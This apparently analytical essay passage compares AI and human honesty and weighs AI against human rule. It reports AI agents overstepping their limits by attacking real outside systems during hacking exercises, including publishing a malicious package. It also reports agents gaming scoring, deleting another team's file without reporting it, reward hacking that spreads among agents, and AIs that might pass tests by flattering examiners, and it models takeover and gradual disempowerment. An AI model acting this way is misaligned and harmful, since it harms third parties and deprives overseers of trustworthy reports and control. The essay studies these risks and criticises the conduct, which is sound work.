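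People can also lose sight of their values when they are busy with a task. For *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students across a campus to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry, even though some of the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan. Failing to help a stranger is much less serious than attacking one. A human security tester who did what Mythos 5 did could expect to lose their job and perhaps be prosecuted.

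### Convenient mistakes

Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid kinds of argument and counted how often each model used them. Every such argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real.

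Lack of ability doesn't explain the errors, because Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. The researchers call this a form of *motivated reasoning*, in which the wish to finish the task influences what the model concludes about the world. People do this too. But many of the attacks included no reasoning about victims that this wish could distort. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% included any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems.

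AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to learn whether the incident was a fluke. Each exercise began with an account of earlier failed attempts, so the model had a reason to look for another way in.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
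| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mainly described an attack as wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mainly predicted that it would be impractical. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's reasoning might attack more often, because more attacks would be practical for it.

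Mythos 5.1 almost never attempted what its predecessor attempted in most runs, and optimists can point out that human nature doesn't change that fast. But OpenAI's models got worse on the same test, from 0% to 7% to 32%. The improvement in Anthropic's models may also be partly an illusion. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the company's newer models suspected this much more often. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better motives and how much from better recognition of tests.

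Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It still broke the limits of its task, but attacking someone believed to be fictional is less damning than attacking someone believed to be real. People in dice-rolling experiments also know they are in an experiment, and Gerlach's comparison of laboratory and field results suggests that this affects their behavior too.

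### Four break-ins during Anthropic's own tests

Other models have behaved similarly to Mythos 5. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking exercises. All the exercises came from the same outside partner. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

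The worst incident again involved Mythos 5. The model published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation. But other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when researchers showed them the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

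Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized that its targets were real, but when Anthropic reran it from various points in the same episode, it usually carried on attacking. A single good act is therefore weak evidence of good character in a system that might act differently next time.

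Anthropic first described the events as closer to operational failures because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgment and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. The same caution applies to judging a chatbot's values from its conversation.

In the assessment, models harmed outsiders while carrying out tasks they had been given, which is evidence that current models aren't already wise and kind. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercises, coordinated with other agents or tried to escape oversight, so they don't fit the caricature of a scheming AI either. Its wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as severe, although most of those transcripts can't have offered much opportunity for one, since an initial scan picked out only 9.2 million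 for closer review.

### Cheating at ordinary work

Most work has nothing to do with hacking, so everyday cheating is a fairer comparison with ordinary human dishonesty. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and overstepping boundaries. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

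The range is enormous. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives these figures:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models whose weights are public | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

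The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences in the ranking mean little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large for any plausible error to explain. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is lower than the 5% of people who cheated when they did the task themselves in Köbis's experiments, but this doesn't show that the model is more honest, because the tasks were different and Gray Swan's figures cover 20 models and no people. The participants could also make money by lying, whereas a model gains no money by tampering with a score. The conclusion also depends on which model is chosen, since the same comparison with Gemini 3.8 Flash would make AI look less honest than people.

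The same model can look honest or dishonest depending on the test. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and attacked an outsider in 1% of AISI's simulated exercises. When Anthropic replicated the Mythos 5 incident using an exercise with no permitted solution, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes the evaluator METR as saying that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a programming test. Testers often look for tasks that will tempt a model to misbehave, because other tasks would not reveal its faults. The resulting percentages would therefore be misleading as estimates of how often models misbehave in everyday work.

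AISI had also measured cheating in its cyber tests before the incident. It counted an action as cheating if the action went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, across 475 runs of each model. These are minimum figures, since the automated monitor may have missed some cases.

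Models are skilled at giving moral advice, but CyberScoop reported that fewer than half called their own cheating wrong when a user challenged them about it. Newer and more capable models didn't cheat more often, which suggests that the cheating comes from how developers train them. But even if the rate stays the same, each act of cheating could do more damage as models become more capable.

### Bad company

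A model that behaves well alone may not do so in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among agents that share their work, using 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents knew that work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's answers. Of the agents that saw a teammate get away with cheating, 94% cheated.

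Catching a cheat had limited effect, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with no record of teammates' work, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

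People's honesty varies with their surroundings too. Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz gave a die-rolling task to 2,568 young people in 23 countries for *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies* (2016). Participants lied more in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. This is a correlation, whereas Vaid changed what the agents saw and measured the effect. The two results don't establish whether models are more easily led than people, but they show that testing one agent at a time is a poor way to predict how thousands will behave together.

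### Behaviour without a supervisor

All these experiments study subordinates. The dice players could lie without being caught, but only for small sums, and lying gave them no power over anyone. Other people set the models' tasks and could switch off the computers they ran on. Good behaviour under those conditions is what we should hope for from a junior employee, but it doesn't show how the employee would behave with absolute power.

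History offers some evidence of how people behave with almost unchecked power, and much of that behaviour has been dreadful. There is no such record for AI. Its absence shouldn't count in AI's favour, but it also doesn't justify assuming that an AI with power would behave as badly as the worst rulers.

The tests may also miss the situations that matter. Anthropic audits its models before release, but it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The audits therefore didn't reveal what Mythos 5 would do. Anthropic has since added such a test and expects that other gaps remain. An AI in charge of a country would also have much more freedom than the tested models to decide which rules applied.

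## How the route to power changes the comparison

An AI that came to rule the world wouldn't be a typical AI, because different routes to power favour different kinds of AI. It could seize power, or people could hand it power, presumably after examining it. Humans might also lose their influence gradually, without any AI seizing power or anyone deciding to give it up. Any comparison of AI and human rule therefore needs to specify how the AI gained power.

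### Takeover as evidence

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the AIs companies might build are humane, each with a 1% chance of taking over, and 10% pursue proxies, each with a 30% chance. Out of 1,000 possible AIs, 9 of the 900 humane ones would take over, and so would 30 of the 100 proxy-pursuers. Proxy-pursuers would therefore account for 30 of the 39 takeovers, or about 77%, despite being only 10% of the possible AIs.

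Now score each future from 0, for a worthless one, to 1, for the best possible. A human-run future gets 0.5, a humane AI's future 0.8 and a proxy-pursuer's 0.05. These scores are also invented. If *p* is the chance that the ruling AI is humane, AI rule is worth on average

0.8*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

This is more than 0.5 only if *p* is above 60%. If people handed power to an AI picked at random, *p* would be 90% and AI rule would be worth about 0.73, more than human rule. After a takeover, *p* is 23% and AI rule is worth about 0.22, less than half as much as human rule. Someone who expects AI to govern well and someone who dreads an AI takeover could therefore agree about every number in the example.

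### Which numbers matter most

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Human rule | AI after a random handover | AI after a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Only half of possible AIs are humane | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Proxy-pursuers have a 5% chance of taking over, not 30% | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| A proxy-pursuer's future is worth 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
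| A humane AI's future is worth 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Human rule is worth only 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

Assuming the humane AI is perfect barely improves the expected outcome of a takeover, because the AI that takes over is probably not the humane one. The outcome depends much more on how bad a proxy-pursuer's future would be, which is the subject of the dispute about value fragility, and on how much more likely a proxy-pursuer is to take over than a humane AI.

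The odds that the AI is humane start at 9 to 1. A proxy-pursuer is 30 times as likely to take over as a humane AI, so after a takeover the odds fall to 3 to 10. Only the ratio of the two takeover chances affects this result. AI rule needs odds better than 3 to 2 to beat human rule, so it would still win after a takeover if the ratio were below 6. With a ratio of 30, about 98% of possible AIs would have to be humane for AI rule to win.

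The example favors AI by scoring the humane AI higher than people. If "humane" means only as good as people, the AI should also score 0.5, and AI rule can't come out ahead of human rule, whatever the route to power. To score higher, the AI has to be better than the people who made it.

### Does a takeover show bad values or only disobedience?

The ratio of 30 assumes that good values strongly discourage an AI from seizing power. Tom Davidson questions this in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. Even an AI with excellent long-term goals has a motive to take over, because more power would help it achieve them. He thinks whether it does so depends mainly on whether it cooperates and respects the law, property and other people's freedom. A takeover is therefore strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI corrigible, but only moderate evidence that they failed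 to give it good goals.

If an AI's willingness to seize power were unrelated to its other values, the ratio would be 1. An AI that had taken over would be just as likely to be humane as any other AI.

That goes too far. Respect for other people's freedom is a large part of being humane, and an AI that takes over either lacks this respect or is willing to override it. The same careless training could also make the AI disobedient and give it bad goals. But Davidson is right that a disobedient AI can still have good goals, just as somebody who breaks into a laboratory to free the monkeys can have contempt for the law and still care about the monkeys.

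Davidson also posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, where it led to a long argument. Evan Hubinger replied that Davidson's view is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. He expected alignment to become harder as companies relied more on reinforcement learning that rewards results. In his view, the difficulty of alignment affects both how likely an AI takeover is and how bad it would be.

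Another commenter already expected any AI capable of taking over to have more or less random goals, so he would learn almost nothing new from a takeover. For example, if only 1% of possible AIs are humane, AI rule is worth about 0.06 after a random handover and 0.05 after a takeover. The route to power matters most to people who think AIs vary a lot, since convinced pessimists will oppose every route and convinced optimists may not mind any of them.

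A third commenter pointed out that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where it narrowly succeeds with worlds where it narrowly fails. If alignment narrowly fails, the AI might keep some human values, which would raise the proxy-pursuer's score. As the table shows, a large enough increase would reverse the result.

### When a human seizes power

The same reasoning applies to a person who uses AI to take over. Suppose that 90% of the people in a position to try would rule tolerably, for a score of 0.5, while 10% are ruthless and would score 0.1. If the tolerable ones have a 1% chance of seizing power and the ruthless ones a 30% chance, 77% of those who succeed will be ruthless, and the average score of everyone who succeeds will be about 0.19, slightly below the AI's 0.22. But if a ruthless ruler scores 0.15, the average rises to 0.23, slightly above the AI's.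 Nobody can estimate the real numbers nearly well enough to tell whether the human or the AI would be better when the scores are this close.

Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour and can monitor them far more closely than anyone can monitor a child. He wrote that the AIs of early 2025 were kinder and more honest than people. He admits that we know less about the values of future AIs than about those of humans, so the worst AIs could be worse than the worst people, and an AI takeover would tend to select those AIs. But a human takeover would also tend to select people with the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Such people may also be sadistic or vengeful, and Davidson thinks an AI is less likely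 to be either.

The cyberattacks by Claude models in 2026 make Davidson's praise of current AIs look too favorable, although the attacks don't show cruelty. He also warned that developers would increasingly train AIs on automated tasks, which reward efficiency and making progress every minute. An AI with mainly those drives might waste most of the future. Davidson notes that many human tyrants do terrible things to keep power, and that a tyrant who could no longer lose it would have less reason to do them.

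His critics on LessWrong disagreed most about whether a dictator could be as bad as extinction. One argued that almost everything people want, apart from physical comfort, involves other people, so even a tyrant who wants everyone to cower needs to keep some people alive. Another replied that Hitler needed the cooperation of other humans, and that he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone he chose with an AI, which could be funnier and more loyal than any human courtier. The first commenter answered that even if most people died and the rest lived in misery, their descendants might one day recover, which would be impossible after extinction.

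This is the best reason to prefer the human usurper, and it doesn't depend on the usurper being nice. It would be weaker if, as another commenter expected, the same technology let a dictator live forever and put down every revolt.

A usurper might also care less than an AI about distant galaxies. One commenter thought a dictator's rule would be worst nearby, and that most of the universe might turn out well because he would never see it. Someone else objected that a dictator who wanted to live as long as physics allows would use those galaxies as fuel.

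How people get hold of a powerful AI matters because those who would steal one from a badly guarded company are probably worse than those who would otherwise control it. A company that refuses to use its own model because it seems dangerous, but fails to protect it from thieves, could bring about a worse takeover than the one it was trying to prevent.

### Soares's four futures

Definitions can also determine the result of a comparison before anyone considers the evidence. In a 2022 essay that his colleague Rob Bensinger expanded and edited, Nate Soares gave his guesses about four possible futures. Bensinger asked him to sort the outcomes into seven categories. The best was "Strong Utopia", which achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value. "Unconscious Meh" is a future with little or no consciousness that is no worse than an empty universe. Soares called his numbers unstable and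 off the cuff.

| Future | How the essay defines it | Soares's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Humans with aligned superintelligence | People solve every problem in aiming it at what they would ideally want. | The best of the four by far |
| Unaided humans | People never build advanced AI or radically increase their own intelligence. | A 50% chance that aliens overrun us, 30% that an alien-built misaligned AI does, and 20% that we keep our part of the universe |
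| Aliens | A random species that has solved its own alignment problem takes over tomorrow. | Much better than nothing on average, though perhaps only a quarter to a third likely that many advanced species are conscious |
| Misaligned AI | People deploy a superintelligence that isn't aligned with what they would ideally want. | Very probably "Unconscious Meh" |

Soares ranked the futures in this order and suspected that a lot of value is lost at each step. His estimate for unaided humans is low mainly because he thought that without superintelligence we would eventually meet aliens who had it, rather than because of human wickedness. He expected people to do fairly well if no aliens came and groups who disliked how things were going could always leave and settle elsewhere.

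One reader complained that aligned AI was good by definition and misaligned AI bad by definition. Bensinger largely accepted this about aligned AI but not about misaligned AI, because an AI that didn't do exactly what we wanted could still do something quite similar. He also said he would count an AI as aligned if it turned out to do what people wanted without any effort on their part. This takes the luckiest accidents out of the misaligned category, though they are mostly what the optimists in this debate are hoping for.

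The aliens get a similar advantage, because the essay covers only species that solved their alignment problem. Soares guessed that a third of advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, and the third row excludes them. The top row excludes people who align a superintelligence with a dictator, unless a dictator's wishes count as what "we" would ideally want.

The gap between unaided humans and misaligned AI is a substantive prediction. Soares expected evolved aliens to have more in common with us than an AI would, because evolution shaped them too. But AIs, unlike aliens, learn from human writing, and the evidence since 2022 that language models pick up recognizably human characters counts against his prediction. Another reader was surprised by his confidence in "Unconscious Meh". They gave it 60%, a mild dystopia 30%, and a conscious but not very good future 10%. They thought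 an AI trained to predict humans would care about things that mattered to people but get them wrong, which could be worse than not caring at all.

### A handover isn't a random draw

In the worked example, people hand power to an AI picked at random, but in practice they would choose one. If they chose well, this would favour AI rule. Suppose 70% of possible AIs are humane, and people hand over power only to an AI that passes a test. If 90% of humane AIs and 10% of proxy-pursuers pass, the chance that the chosen AI is humane rises to 95%.

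A test can also select the wrong AIs. Suppose that only half of the humane AIs pass, because they admit their faults, while 95% of the proxy-pursuers pass by telling the examiners what they want to hear. Out of 1,000 AIs, 350 humane ones and 285 proxy-pursuers pass. The chance that the chosen AI is humane falls to 55%, below the 60% needed to justify handing over power. Handing power to the AI that passed is then worth about 0.46, less than the 0.5 from keeping it. An AI picked at random without a test would be worth about 0.58.

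Much also depends on why people give AI power. The executives who clashed in November 2026 argued about whether an AI could deserve authority, but a company that gives decisions to AI because its rivals have done so wants whichever AI makes the most money, whether or not it is humane. If enough companies and governments do this, AI could come to rule without anyone having chosen that outcome.

### Losing influence gradually

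Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe this third route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voters and customers influence these systems deliberately, but the systems' dependence on human work may matter even more. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and wages and other pay for labour have been about 60% for over a century. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want your money, and you mostly have money because somebody wants your work. If AI did nearly all the work, the money that now pays people for their labour would go elsewhere.

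Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them reasons to educate the public and share power with it. Even a totalitarian state needs humans to staff its secret police. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines to keep order could ignore its citizens much more safely.

Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. A company that has replaced its workers can use the profits to lobby for weaker rules and influence public opinion. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford land, energy or food even though the economy is booming. They write that, at worst, people might live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and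 housed by a system they don't understand or influence.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses this argument alongside Bales's account of three ways in which AI could disempower people: by exercising power over them, by undermining their ability to get what they want, and by playing the main role in deciding humanity's future. A takeover would probably involve all three. If AI gained power gradually, people might keep their comforts but still lose their say in the future.

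The inference from takeover doesn't apply here, because no AI has done anything that reveals bad values, and every AI might be honest and obedient. Kulveit and colleagues stress that aligning each system with its designers isn't enough, since the designers are under pressure too. The relevant comparison is therefore between today's institutions, which have people in them, and similar institutions that no longer need people. Christiano's automated PepsiCo illustrates this future better than a kindly robot or Clippy does.

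Kulveit and colleagues measure alignment by whether a system gives people what they want, and they say they aren't judging whether existing systems are just. Factory farming counts as aligned by this measure, so a harsh critic of humanity might not regret losing that alignment. But an economy that stopped serving people wouldn't start serving farm animals. Competition would still reward low costs, and fewer decisions would involve anyone who might feel sorry for them.

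The process could begin before AIs replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If a team is faster but its work expresses values its human members wouldn't have expressed alone, that work could displace work that reflects what people care about.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let this happen. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds the process back, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People also respond to what they think is coming, which is why a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. He expects political movements, countermovements and large differences between countries, and he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society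 before the AI arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that people would have to organize it through the same governments and media they were losing control of. This is plausible late in the process but not early on, when people still have votes, jobs and the ability to strike. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it isn't entirely reassuring, because a serious conflict over AI could give somebody a reason to seize power.

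### Can people change their minds later?

An argument from *option value* might settle the matter in favor of human control, even for someone very unsure which future would be better. Humans who keep control can still hand it over if they later discover that AIs would do better, but if they hand it over first and regret it, they may be unable to take it back. One reader raised this in response to Matthew Barnett's argument that unaligned AI might be no worse than aligned AI by utilitarian standards.

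Barnett replied that this way of counting options arbitrarily gives special weight to human values. In his view, the people now alive will be replaced in any case. They can die of old age and leave the world to the next generation, or they can build advanced AI, risk being replaced by it and perhaps live much longer. If they delay, people who might have been saved will die in the meantime. Barnett cites models by the economist Chad Jones, in some of which AI's benefits justify accepting even a one-in-three chance of extinction. In other versions, where extra wealth soon stops adding much to people's welfare, the acceptable risk is far lower unless AI also lengthens lives.

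Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, took Barnett to mean that keeping humans in control preserves an option that you value only if you expect them to see things roughly as you do and to choose reasonably. On this reading, if people would spend nearly everything on their own consumption whatever they learned, leaving them the choice would have little point. Barnett agreed with this summary of the principle. He at first also accepted Greenblatt's suggestion that, on Barnett's view, most of the value would come from the minds of AI workers, but then withdrew that and said his argument didn't depend on it.

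Greenblatt disagreed strongly with Barnett. He expects thoughtful humans to converge a good deal on views like his as they reflect, and AIs to do so less, because current training would give them messy and peculiar values. MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about human convergence weaken his case, but it doesn't require everyone to converge. He thinks most of the value comes from people who deliberately set out to create it. If he's right, a thoughtful minority with a share of the resources might be enough.

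The worked example shows how much the value of waiting depends on human judgment. Suppose again that 90% of possible AIs are humane, so that an immediate handover to a random AI is worth about 0.73. If people wait, learn which kind of AI they have and hand over power only to a humane one, the result is worth 0.77. If they choose badly and keep power forever, it is worth 0.5. Ignoring any loss from delay, waiting is better only if they have at least an 83% chance of choosing well. If 70% of possible AIs are humane, a 36% chance is enough. If 60% or fewer are humane, waiting is at least as good even if people never hand over power.

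Barnett's objection is strong for someone who is already fairly confident that AI will be humane and thinks people are too stubborn or selfish ever to admit it. But most of the evidence about training and behaviour is a reason to be unsure whether AI will be humane, and the objection is weak for someone who is unsure.

Another reader suggested a version of the argument that doesn't favour humans. On this view, we should protect the range of paths the future could take. A mediocre AI that took power too early could prevent better AIs and better human societies from ever existing. Even someone who doesn't care whether humans or machines inherit the universe therefore has a reason not to hand power to the first AI that seeks it.

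All this assumes that human control keeps the option open and AI rule closes it, which isn't always true. A human dictator could forbid any later handover. People could also give an AI power for a limited time. One commenter on Davidson's essay imagined a "guardian" AI with a fixed term, after which humanity could choose a different model or none. It would be hard to make sure that the guardian left.

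*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Humans could formally keep their parliaments and elections and still meet both conditions, if years of delegation had left nobody able to run anything without the AIs. The gradual route is especially dangerous in this respect, because people could lose the option to change course without ever noticing a moment when they had to decide.
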